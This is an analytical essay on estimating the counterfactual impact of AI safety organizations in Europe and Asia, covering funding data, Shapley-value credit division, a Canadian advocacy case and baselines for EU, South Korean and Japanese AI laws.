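# Measuring the counterfactual impact of AI safety organizations outside the main hubs

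## The organizations, the outcomes they claim, and who wants to know

AI safety is a field of research, policy work and training aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm, either through misuse or because people lose control of it. Most of the field's full-time workers, and most of the foundations that fund them, are in three main hubs: the San Francisco Bay Area, London together with Oxford and Cambridge, and Washington. A smaller number of organizations work from Brussels, Paris, Berlin, Beijing, Tokyo, Singapore and other cities, and many report having changed a law, produced research that others rely on, or brought new people into the field. Checking such a claim requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the organization had not acted, but records cover only what happened.

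### Where the staff and the money are

Roughly 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organizations in 2025, about 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Perhaps one in ten worked for a group headquartered in continental Europe or Asia, excluding European Commission officials. That share is uncertain because counts of this kind start from organizations that call themselves AI safety groups, so they tend to miss university laboratories, especially in China, that do similar work under another name.

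A fuller count may come from MATS Research, a training programme for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, which paid a contractor in spring 2026 to find every organization in the field and work out its headcount and yearly spending. The contractor's notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), explain why this is difficult. The same people hold senior posts at several organizations, often because a donor took an advisory role at each group he funded. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 other groups, and only part of its work concerns AI. Many websites turn out to be weekend projects. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network through which established Chinese institutions represent the country abroad and advise its government, has no staff and almost no budget. The contractor thinks it is effective, but any measure that weighs organizations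 by payroll would put its importance at zero.

AI talent also moves to a few cities within Europe. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says that sought-after European AI experts often leave for better pay in the United States, or settle in London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam or Barcelona rather than Brussels.

The most current overview of funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform Manifund updates regularly. On 1 November 2026 it covered thirteen funders, whose figures add up to about $570 million given in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another. Only one of the thirteen, the Astralis Foundation, names Europe and Asia as its focus. It plans to move about $100 million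 in 2026, about 5% of the total.

Other funders also give in these regions, but figures from one of them suggest that the share is not much larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in grants. SaferAI in Paris received $311,000, The Future Society $336,000, the Simon Institute in Geneva $400,000 and the Singapore AI Safety Hub $336,000, together 4% of the total. Adding ACS Research in Prague, the ILINA Program in Nairobi and OAISIS, a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers, brings the share to just under 8%. The AI Futures Project in Berkeley received $2.04 million in the same round, more than the first four groups combined.

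### Kinds of organization

Policy groups try to change what governments require of AI companies. The Future Society, a nonprofit with an American legal entity, works on EU rules. SaferAI, in Paris, rates how well AI companies manage risk and helps write technical standards. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), also in Paris, advises officials and explains AI risks to the French public. Pour Demain is a Swiss think tank with staff in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, also has an office there.

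The training programmes include Talos, which brings people early in their careers to Brussels to work on AI policy, and ML4Good, which runs short, intensive courses in machine learning and AI safety. ML4Good and CeSIA both grew out of EffiSciences, which began as a student group at the Écoles Normales Supérieures in France. Anyone assessing one of these three has to decide how much of its record to credit to the other two.

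Research groups produce papers and methods. ACS Research in Prague studies how AI systems and people behave when many of them interact, and the KIRA Center in Berlin works on questions closer to policy. In Asia, some groups work mainly with governments and the experts around them. Concordia AI, in Beijing, advises on AI safety and tracks Chinese research and policy for readers in China and abroad. AI Safety Asia works with officials in several Asian countries.

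These organizations are outside the hubs to varying degrees. The Future of Life Institute's Brussels office is a branch of an American organization. SaferAI is French, but some of its money comes through a fund whose corporate staff hold their team weeks in the Bay Area. Astralis is a British not-for-profit with a Swedish sister foundation and a team spread over Britain, Sweden and the United States. Money also moves from outside the hubs into them. Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has had grants from a foundation in Berlin. Some hub funding is open to almost anyone. The first round of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million.

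These ties affect estimates of counterfactual impact. If a Californian donor funds a Brussels group, then without that group the donor would probably have paid someone else, perhaps a branch office of a hub organization, to do something similar.

### The outcomes they claim

An output is something an organization produces, such as a paper, a meeting or a trained fellow. An outcome is a change in what other people do. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, which the economist Monika Schnitzer convened and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center edited, is an output. It is a long plan with recommendations and details for carrying them out. If a ministry adopts one of the recommendations, that is an outcome. Annual reports often list outputs and outcomes together, so readers can mistake an output such as "we briefed forty officials" for an outcome.

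Organizations outside the hubs claim three kinds of outcome. The first is a changed rule, such as a clause in a law, standard or code that would be different without the organization. The second is research that others use, as when a company adopts a testing method or other scientists build on a result. The third is a changed career, as when a lawyer or an engineer now works on AI safety and a programme helped lead them there.

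Counting outputs is much easier than establishing any of these. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of frontier (most advanced) models in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. The rise is good evidence that Chinese researchers are writing more about the subject, but it doesn't show whether any Chinese AI company has trained or tested a model differently because of the papers.

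Claims about changed rules mostly concern the European Union, where the European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of a law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then each decide what changes they want. Their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed talks called trilogues to agree on a common text, which Parliament and the Council must both approve. Outside groups can send comments and ask for meetings throughout, but they do not take part in the trilogues, where negotiators work out much of the final wording.

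The AI Act went through this process between April 2021, when the Commission proposed it, and August 2024, when it came into force. It bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for others, and puts duties on companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, including the most advanced ones. Those duties are broad, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 spells out how a company can meet them. Independent experts wrote the Code over several drafts, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups, and companies choose whether to sign it. An organization may therefore claim influence on the Act, the Code, or both, and the evidence for each looks quite different.

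The officials these organizations try to influence have their own expertise. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of GPAI models, has more than 140 staff, and over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. SaferAI had about 14 people in 2025 and The Future Society about 18. A good idea in an EU text may have come from a small nonprofit, but many people at the Commission could also have thought of it.

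### From money to reduced risk

Funders care about outcomes because they hope some will make a catastrophe less likely. Their money is meant to pay for outputs, some of which lead to those outcomes. Any of these steps can fail. A group may spend a grant and finish nothing, officials may ignore a sound report, and a new rule may be useless or even harmful, for instance if companies satisfy it on paper and grow less careful elsewhere.

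Accounts and publications show fairly well whether money became outputs. The link from outputs to outcomes is harder to establish, though it leaves evidence that an evaluator can look for. Nobody can observe the final link, from outcomes to a lower risk of catastrophe. Suppose a law lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period from 3% to 2.5%. A catastrophe is unlikely either way, and because history runs only once, the record will not show which probability was the true one.

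People who argue for funding work outside the hubs still have to take a view on that link. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals on what countries other than the United States and China can do, Astralis Foundation writes that some of them have already made the path to very powerful AI safer. Its three examples are the AI Act with its codes, the British model of a government AI safety institute that other states copied, and the research agenda that Singapore brought American and Chinese scientists together to write. All three exist, and one can investigate who brought them about. The claim that they lowered the risk is a judgement that may well be right, but it rests on arguments about how AI companies respond to rules and research, and no study of a Paris or Singapore nonprofit could confirm it.

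### Who pays, and what they have to decide

Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Most of the money it spends comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and was still preparing its first AI safety grants in mid-2026. Longview Philanthropy advises very rich donors on where to give. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors. Its grantees include the Simon Institute and the Singapore AI Safety Hub. The Survival and Flourishing Fund took on Moskovitz as a second donor in 2026. In Berlin, the investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years through the Global Technology Risk (GTR) Foundation, which had already supported the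 KIRA Center and Safe AI Germany.

The figures below are Manifund's estimates. The last column counts staff who work on AI safety grants, in full-time equivalents.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 |
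| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| GTR Foundation | no figure | about $10M | 2 |

Coefficient Giving expects to move some $13 million for each person on its AI staff, and Astralis about $8 million. Staff with that much to give away have little time to find out what happened in a ministry in Tokyo or a committee room in Brussels, and the grantee's own account is the easiest to get. A later section covers how funders have judged such groups.

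Funders already face these decisions. Astralis closed its call for proposals on 23 October 2026 and promised final answers within eight weeks. It has around $10 million to allocate, mostly in grants of between $100,000 and $2 million, and its reviewers have to judge whether another policy group in Seoul or The Hague would add anything. In September, Coefficient Giving invited founders to propose new AI safety organizations, with funding that starts at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million, which raises the question of where those organizations should be.

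The sums may grow a great deal, or they may shrink. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, points out that many safety donors hold their wealth in AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted put the chance at at least 10%. A funder who has to cut grants needs to know which groups have made a difference even more than one who is expanding.

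People who want to start a national AI safety course often hear that they should send applicants to BlueDot Impact instead, a large online provider that also makes grants and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. Whether a local course is worth paying for then depends on whom BlueDot misses. In March 2025 BlueDot was accepting 28% of applicants to its AI alignment course and 47% to its governance course, and some of the people it turned down later took a course run by a group in Hungary. Nobody recorded what they would have done if the Hungarian course had not existed.

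## Counterfactual impact, contribution and credit

To know what the Hungarian course achieved, one would take what its students went on to do and subtract what they would have done without it. That difference is the course's counterfactual impact. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as the value of the world with the agent minus the value of the world without. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a clause in a law, the formula becomes:

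counterfactual impact = (p₁ − p₀) × V

Here p₁ is the probability of the outcome if the organization acts, p₀ is the baseline probability if it does not, and V is the value of the outcome.

Suppose a small group in Brussels lobbies for a clause requiring AI companies to open their models to outside testers, and the clause would be worth 100 units of whatever the funder cares about. The clause has a 30% chance of passing without the group and a 35% chance with it. The group's impact is 0.05 × 100, or 5 units. If its lobbying annoyed officials so much that the chance fell below 30%, the impact would be negative.

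If the clause passes, a fair estimate of the group's impact is 14 units, not the 100 it will be tempted to claim. Assuming that the group's lobbying never defeats a clause that would otherwise have passed, 30 out of every 35 cases in which the clause passes would have gone the same way without the group. The chance that this success depended on the group is therefore 5 in 35, or about 14%.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that very small chances still count when the stakes are large. His example was an American voter with a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. Since there were about two hundred million Americans, the vote was worth casting if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of voting. The same reasoning can justify a grant to a group that will probably change nothing. But the case for the grant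 then depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, because a group that raises the chance of a good outcome by half a percentage point looks much like one that raises it by five.

Sometimes an organization gets a government to do sooner what it would have done later. The formula is then:

counterfactual impact = value per year × years gained

Suppose a rule worth 20 units a year takes effect in 2027, and without the group it would have taken effect in 2029. The group gained two years, worth 40 units. Crediting it with the rule's first ten years would give 200. Usually the evaluator doesn't know whether the rule would have come later or not at all. If there was a 70% chance of it coming in 2029 and a 30% chance of it not coming within the ten years, the impact is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 200, or 88 units. Of those, 60 come from the possibility that the government would not have acted in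 that period, so the estimate depends mainly on how likely that was. Evidence for that probability has to come from the government's earlier plans and from what similar governments did. The formula also gives every year equal weight, though a testing rule is worth more if it arrives before the first dangerous model than after it.

The baseline includes what other funders would have done with their money. In Sempere's example from global health, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets. If it had spent nothing, Britain's aid department would have spent $500,000 on nets, which it now spends on something half as good. The foundation's impact is therefore $750,000: the $1 million it spent, minus the $500,000 of nets that would have been bought anyway, plus $250,000 for the department's other project. The same calculation applies to a Californian donor who supports a Brussels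 group that a German foundation would otherwise have funded.

### Contribution, credit and preference attainment

An organization can help cause an outcome and still have no counterfactual impact on it. Parfit imagines that he can save either J's life or K's arm. If he doesn't save J, someone else certainly will, but nobody else can save K's arm. In ordinary speech, whoever saves J's life has benefited J. Parfit argues that a person deciding what to do should ignore that benefit and save the arm, since J would be saved anyway.

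Saving J would be a contribution, meaning that the rescuer was one of the causes of J's survival. Evaluators of public programmes often settle for showing contribution because it is easier to establish than counterfactual impact. Contribution analysis, developed by the Canadian evaluator John Mayne around 2000, starts from a written account of how the programme was supposed to produce its result. The evaluator checks whether each step happened and what else could have produced the result. If the steps happened and the other influences don't fully account for the result, the evaluator concludes that the programme was probably one of the causes. Such a study can establish that officials read a paper and used its argument. It doesn't estimate p₀, so it can't show whether they would have made the same decision without the paper.

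Credit is the share of an outcome that people agree to give each party, and it affects reputations and prizes. These shares normally add up to the whole outcome, but counterfactual impacts need not.

Preference attainment is the degree to which a final decision matches what a group asked for. Lobbying researchers like it because they can calculate it from documents. A group that asked for four amendments and got three scores 75%. But the score doesn't measure how much the group changed the decision. A group that asks only for what the minister has already decided scores 100%, and a group that demands a ban may score zero even if the demand scares a government that had been doing nothing into adopting a reporting rule.

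### Two groups and one clause

Suppose that two groups both press for the testing clause, and that either group's effort would have been enough. Removing one group would not have changed the outcome, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, although together they won a clause worth 100. Sempere's example of this problem, called overdetermination, is calculus. Newton and Leibniz invented it at roughly the same time, so the world would still have had it if only one of them had worked on it.

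Now suppose the clause needs both groups, perhaps because A has the technical argument and B knows the negotiators. If either had not taken part, there would be no clause, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100 units. Together they can claim 200 units for a clause worth 100.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* argues that this total is not the accounting error it appears to be. In its example, a panel of three judges decides a debate by two votes to one. Either judge in the majority could have reversed the result, and the winning debater could have done so by not showing up, so three people are each counterfactually responsible for the same victory. All three claims of responsibility are true, but adding them together would be a mistake.

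The zeros are more dangerous, because a funder who acted on both would drop both groups and lose the clause. Parfit's remedy is to consider the effects of sets of acts as well as single acts. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference, but both acted wrongly because together they killed him. Parfit limits the set to the smallest group of people who would all have had to act differently to prevent the harm, which excludes bystanders. By the same reasoning, A and B have a joint impact of 100, and the funder can drop either one without losing the clause, but not both.

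### The Shapley value

Another response is to divide the 100 units between the groups, using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for cooperative game theory. Each group's share is the average of what it adds when the groups join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

Two groups can join in two orders. If either group alone is enough, the first to join adds 100 and the second adds nothing. If the clause needs both groups, the first adds nothing and the second adds 100. In both cases, each group's contribution averages 50 across the two orders.

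| | Either group suffices | Clause needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact of each group | 0 | 100 |
| Sum of the two impacts | 0 | 200 |
| Shapley value of each group | 50 | 50 |
| Sum of the Shapley values | 100 | 100 |
| What a funder loses by dropping one group | 0 | 100 |

Sempere favours the Shapley value because it always adds up to the total, treats equal parties equally, and doesn't depend on who arrived first. It can also keep donors from choosing a worse outcome. If Alice and Bob each have $1,000, they can jointly fund a $2,000 project that yields 15 units, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that yields 10. If each expects the other to back the large project, each counts all 15 units as their own impact and prefers that to 10, so together they produce 15 units instead of 20. By Shapley value, each would count only 7.5 units for the large project and choose a small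 one. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and calls the Shapley value indisputably correct wherever people cooperate.

Choosing projects by Shapley value can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 into a large project and can't get it back. Alice can complete that project and produce 15 units, or fund a small project and produce 10. Her Shapley value for the large project is still 7.5, so if she chooses by Shapley value, she funds the small one and Bob's money is wasted.

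Parfit had earlier made a similar objection to judging an act by its share of a joint result. In one of his cases, floodwater threatens a hundred miners, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that would save them. Only four people are available, and one of them could instead save fifty lives elsewhere alone. That person's share of the rescue is 25 lives, so the rule favours leaving, but then a hundred people would die so that fifty could be saved. In another version, four others are ready to go to the mine, and the person deciding could save ten people elsewhere. If all five go to the mine, each one's share is 20 lives, so the rule favours joining them, but the other four could save the miners without help, and the ten people elsewhere would die. Simple Shapley values give the same shares as the rule Parfit rejected, so following them would lead to the wrong choice in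 both cases.

The Shapley value also depends on how one counts the parties. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates 30% of its ten million people, and a charity that raises the figure to 35% by sending reminders. If the government counts as one party, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, though nobody has acted differently. An evaluator of an EU law would have to decide whether the Council is one party or 27 governments. The calculation also requires a value for every combination of parties, and only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten parties actually occurred.

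A funder choosing whom to support next is therefore better off estimating the counterfactual impact of each grant alone and of combinations of grants. Alice and Bob don't need a formula if they can talk to each other. The Shapley value is more useful afterwards, for instance for splitting a prize among groups that already agree on who took part.

### How three organizations count one career

A hypothetical engineer in Budapest takes a local AI safety course, then a fellowship in Brussels, then a job at a think tank. She would not have applied for the fellowship without the course, the think tank would not have hired her without the fellowship, and no other employer in the field had an opening. Each of the three organizations can truthfully report that her AI safety career would not have happened without it, so a reader who adds up their annual reports will count three careers. If the career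 is worth 90 units, their claims total 270 units, whereas the Shapley value would give each organization 30.

Cost estimates have the same problem. Say the course spent $2,000 on Marta, the fellowship $20,000 and the think tank $78,000. The course reports one career for $2,000, and a donor might conclude that $200,000 would produce a hundred. That would be true only if a hundred more fellowships and jobs were unfilled. Otherwise, another career would cost closer to $100,000, the total the three organizations spent. Sempere makes the same point with an example in which four parties each spend $5,000 to save one life together. Each can claim to have saved a life for $5,000, but saving another would cost $20,000.

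Whether the course made any difference depends on who else wanted the job. In another of Sempere's examples, seven equally qualified people with nothing else to do apply for a post worth 100 units. No applicant has any counterfactual impact, because another would have taken the post, while the employer's counterfactual impact is 100. The Shapley values are 87.5 for the employer and about 1.8 for each applicant (Sempere's printed figures, 85.7 and 2.4, are for six applicants). A course that trains an eighth such person adds nothing to the total. If the employer had searched for a year without finding anyone, the same course might have been responsible for most of the impact.

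A funder who pays for the course, the fellowship and the think tank can avoid double counting by counting Marta once and comparing the impact of her career with everything the funder spent on it. This is harder when three funders each pay for one of these and want a success to report.

### A claim from Canada

AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS), a nonprofit that began in 2022, publishes plans for what the federal government should do about AI. According to AIGS Canada's *Our Work*, the government adopted the top recommendation of both the 2023 and the 2024 plan. Most readers will take this to mean that AIGS made a difference, which follows only if all of these are true:

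1. AIGS recommended each step before the government decided on it.
2. The government did what AIGS had recommended.
3. The recommendation reached the people who decided, and influenced them.
4. Without AIGS, the government would have been less likely to act, or would have acted later.
5. The step was worth taking.

The timing is consistent with AIGS Canada having influenced two government decisions. AIGS Canada's *Governing AI* (2023), released on 18 October 2023, listed first an expert team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. At the end of July 2024, the government made Mark Schaan deputy secretary to the cabinet for AI and set up a secretariat in that office, as Schaan recounts in Global Government Forum's *Boosting productivity with AI* (2025). AIGS Canada's *Governing AI* (2024) called for a Ministry of AI, and Evan Solomon became Canada's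 first AI minister on 13 May 2025. The dates don't show when officials began planning either step, which may have been before AIGS published anything.

How closely the government followed the recommendations is more debatable. The secretariat was located where AIGS had proposed and worked across departments, as AIGS wanted. Schaan lists five areas of work for it, of which the first is speeding up the use of AI and the fourth is safety and security. The ministry is a weaker match. AIGS wanted a new department to house the AI regulators, because the existing one, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), had to both promote the industry and regulate it. Under Canada Gazette's *Order Designating the Department of Industry and the Department of Canadian Heritage* (2025), dated the day Solomon took office, the new minister is supported by two existing departments rather than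 a separate AI ministry. One of them is ISED, whose legal name is the Department of Industry.

Both steps also have explanations that don't involve AIGS. Before the government announced Schaan's post, it had already added officials to manage other matters that cut across departments, such as clean growth and emergency preparedness (Hemmadi, 2024, *Innovation department's top AI official elevated to new role in Privy Council*). The idea of a department for AI was older than AIGS. In *Why creating an AI department is not a good idea* (Policy Options, 2020), the public servant Mark Robbins wrote that people often asked him why Canada had none, and mentioned that the United Arab Emirates already had an AI minister.

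Mark Carney became prime minister after AIGS published its 2024 plan and before Canada appointed its first AI minister. He had campaigned on AI's economic potential and promised money for training, adoption and commercialization, according to Cochrane Eagle's *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025). Urquhart (2025), in *Canada's proposed federal budget prioritizes AI investment initiatives*, read the new post as a sign of the same priorities. AIGS had argued for a ministry largely to keep promotion and regulation apart, so if its argument had persuaded Carney, one would expect him to have created a department separate from ISED.

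Some evidence favors AIGS. These were its top recommendations, so it did not pick them from a long list after they succeeded, although both plans also urged the government to pass the AI and Data Act, which failed. AIGS says that few other organizations were calling for either step. If so, the match between its recommendations and the government's actions is less likely to be chance, especially for a request as specific as a team in the Privy Council Office. But that office is an obvious place for work that several departments share, and other groups had similar aims. The Hill Times quotes Matt Hatfield of the campaign group OpenMedia welcoming the new minister because the post separated AI further from ISED.

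Further analysis would require knowing who first proposed each post, what reasons they gave, and whether they had seen an AIGS paper before making up their minds. Drafts, dated briefing notes and interviews with the officials could establish this, and might also show how close the government came to choosing something else.

The value of the secretariat also depends on how long it lasted. In 2025 Carney told Schaan to support the AI minister directly, and by October Schaan was an associate deputy minister at ISED, according to ISED's *Mark Schaan*. A Privy Council Office (2026) chart of senior posts, dated 17 August, lists no deputy secretary for AI, though a smaller team may remain. Suppose the post did one year of useful work, worth 10 units. If the government would never have created the post without AIGS, the group's impact was 10 units. If the 2023 plan raised the chance of its creation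 from 50% to 52%, the impact was 0.2 units. The public record fits the lower figure better, but the order of events would be the same either way.

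## What governments would have done anyway: the EU, Japan and South Korea

The Canadian case depends on p₀, the chance that the government would have acted without AIGS. An evaluator can estimate it from what the government was already doing, what similar governments did, or what forecasters expected at the time.

### Estimating a baseline

The simplest way to estimate what a government would have done anyway is to extend the trend from before the organization arrived. If a ministry publishes a strategy one year and a consultation the next, a draft law is probably coming. This method assumes the trend would have continued and nothing else changed around the time the organization arrived. In AI policy, something else usually did change. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next two years politicians paid more attention to advanced models while donors gave more to groups that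 lobby about them. A new clause in 2024 could be the result of either the added attention or the added lobbying money.

Comparing the country with a similar one that had no such organization can remove the effect of shared events like ChatGPT. The usual calculation, known as difference-in-differences, is:

impact = change in the place with the group − change in the place without it

Suppose an evaluator scores countries from 0 to 10 on how strictly they regulate advanced models. Country A, where a group is active, rises from 1 to 6, and country B, which has no group, rises from 1 to 4. The group's estimated impact is the difference between the two increases, 5 − 3 = 2 points. This assumes that A would have changed as much as B without the group, and that the group had no effect on B. The first assumption fails if the group opened an office in A because A was about to write a law, as a lobbying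 group sensibly might. The estimate then includes changes that A would have made anyway.

If forecasts are recorded in advance, nobody can revise them after learning the result. But an ordinary forecast already includes the effect of the lobbying that forecasters expect, so a 40% chance for a clause is closer to p₁ than to p₀. The evaluator needs two forecasts, one if the group gets its grant and one if it doesn't. The method assumes that the forecasters know the local politics and that, over many questions, about 40% of the events they give a 40% chance happen.

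All of these methods need a precise question. A government may be almost certain to pass an AI law but unlikely to include a particular duty in it, so the law and each of its clauses need separate baselines.

### The EU before April 2021

The EU was moving towards an AI law before most of the safety groups now in Brussels existed. The European Parliament asked for rules on robots in 2017. In June 2018 the Commission appointed an expert group of 52 people, most of them from companies and universities. The group published ethics guidelines in April 2019 and policy recommendations that June. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for Commission president, promised AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. The Commission instead published a white paper in February 2020 that proposed strict rules for high-risk uses of AI. After a public consultation, it proposed the AI Act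 on 21 April 2021.

The forces behind EU regulation of AI had also produced other EU laws. The Commission wanted one set of rules for the single market before member states wrote 27 different ones, and the Parliament wanted to protect fundamental rights. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, had also convinced many officials that the EU could set rules that foreign companies would follow.

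AI safety organizations played a small part in these years. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, was a member of the 2018 expert group, and researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk answered the 2020 consultation. SaferAI, CeSIA and the KIRA Center did not yet exist. The Commission would very likely have proposed some AI law in about 2021 even if none of these people had taken part.

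The proposal also contained little of what safety groups later wanted. It sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The Council and the Parliament added the GPAI chapter later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service. An organization that arrived in 2022 can therefore claim almost no credit for the Act's existence. Its claim to have influenced the GPAI chapter is worth considering, because in April 2021 nobody could be confident that such a chapter would be written.

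### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's government put an AI law on its agenda in its December 2019 National AI Strategy. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives a detailed account of what followed. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, is a well-informed but partisan source, having advised the science ministry in 2021 not to copy the EU and later worked with the presidential AI council that wants the law amended.

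South Korea's AI law took more than four years to pass. A first bill in 2020 stalled, partly because critics thought it put industry ahead of citizens, according to the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*. Lawmakers then introduced eleven bills in the parliament that sat until 2024. A subcommittee merged them in February 2023, but the merged bill lapsed. Members of the next parliament introduced nineteen more, and on 26 December 2024 it passed a combined text, about three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The crisis didn't delay the law, which suggests that by then some AI law was close to certain.

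Park attributes the form of South Korea's AI Basic Act mainly to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which also regulates telecoms companies. A general AI law gave the ministry authority over AI, which other agencies also wanted to regulate. The ministry cared most about speed, so it put support for industry and new duties into one bill to give companies and campaigners a reason to accept it. Some companies were eager for the law. The head of an AI startup told the Asia Business Daily that parliament should pass it quickly (*Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*).

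The campaigners were human rights lawyers and digital rights groups, and they had one success that outsiders can trace. The ministry wanted the law to state the principle that companies may release AI products first and that regulation comes later. The groups protested in March 2023, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle that August, and the final Act leaves it out. The groups lost on most other points. Byoung-il Oh of the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, writing for APC, an international network of digital rights groups, complains that the Act prohibits no uses of AI, gives people whom AI harms no remedies, and doesn't make GPAI companies disclose their training data. Park, who thinks the Act regulates too much, attributes more influence over it to campaigners than Oh does, and their opposing views of the Act may explain the difference.

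None of the participants Park describes is an AI safety organization. This is weak evidence that no such organization mattered, since Park focuses mostly on other parts of the Act and a small group could have briefed an official unnoticed. Other signs of the field in Korea appeared late. The state's AI Safety Institute opened shortly before the Act passed, with 24 founding partners including Naver, Kakao and several universities. Its director told The Korea Times (2024) that it would support companies rather than regulate them. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director* mentioned SaferAI's ratings of AI companies in January 2025, after the vote.

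Yet Article 32 is close to what AI safety organizations ask for. It covers AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents, and report to the minister. A later decree set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and limited these duties to state-of-the-art systems that could have broad effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights.

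Park links Article 32 to the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and partly to SB 1047, a Californian bill on advanced models that the state's governor vetoed in September 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had co-sponsored that bill. If safety organizations did influence Article 32, they most likely did so through California and the summits, and a group in Seoul would need specific evidence to claim credit.

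Article 32 was also easy to pass. Early in 2026, Park knew of no Korean model above the threshold and expected the article to cover only a few American ones. When the ministry narrowed the rest of the Act by decree to spare Korean businesses, it left Article 32 nearly unchanged because the article applies to so few developers. After Korea hosted a safety summit, a duty that fell only on foreign companies may well have been likely to pass anyway. The value of that duty is also uncertain, since fines under the Act are capped at 30 million won, or about $20,000.

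### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy, asks companies to cooperate with the government, and lets officials investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice. It has no fines, and Park classes it as soft law, which relies on guidance and cooperation rather than penalties.

Fear of falling behind was the main domestic influence on Japan's AI policy. In spring 2023, the governing Liberal Democratic Party published a white paper that treated AI as a chance for economic growth, and officials worried that Japanese companies and households were slow to use it. The government also wanted to lead abroad, and as chair of the G7 in 2023 it started the Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

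Japan might have passed a stricter law. In February 2024, the month the government opened its AI Safety Institute, a working group of the governing party outlined a law that would have required developers of the largest models to test for dangerous abilities, protect their models from theft and report to the state, with penalties if they didn't. These requirements closely followed promises that American AI companies had made at the White House in July 2023. A government panel considered the question in the second half of 2024 and preferred existing laws and voluntary measures. The final Act contains no binding duties for advanced models.

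Japan had a few AI safety organizations by then, including AI Safety Tokyo, which began as a discussion group, and the AI Alignment Network, which started in 2023. Both worked mainly with researchers. The 2024 outline resembles what such groups want, but its wording suggests that the influence came from Washington. The loss of the strict clauses also doesn't prove that the people who argued for them had no impact. If they had raised the clauses' chance of adoption from 10% to 20%, the clauses would still probably have been dropped.

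### Countries that copy one another

Japan and South Korea seem comparable. Both wanted to promote their AI industries, took a leading part in international talks on AI safety, and set up state safety institutes in 2024. Neither had a prominent AI safety lobby, but South Korea adopted binding duties for the most powerful systems and Japan did not. Since two similar countries can differ this much without a prominent lobby, an evaluator can't attribute a difference of the same size between two other countries to a lobby in one of them.

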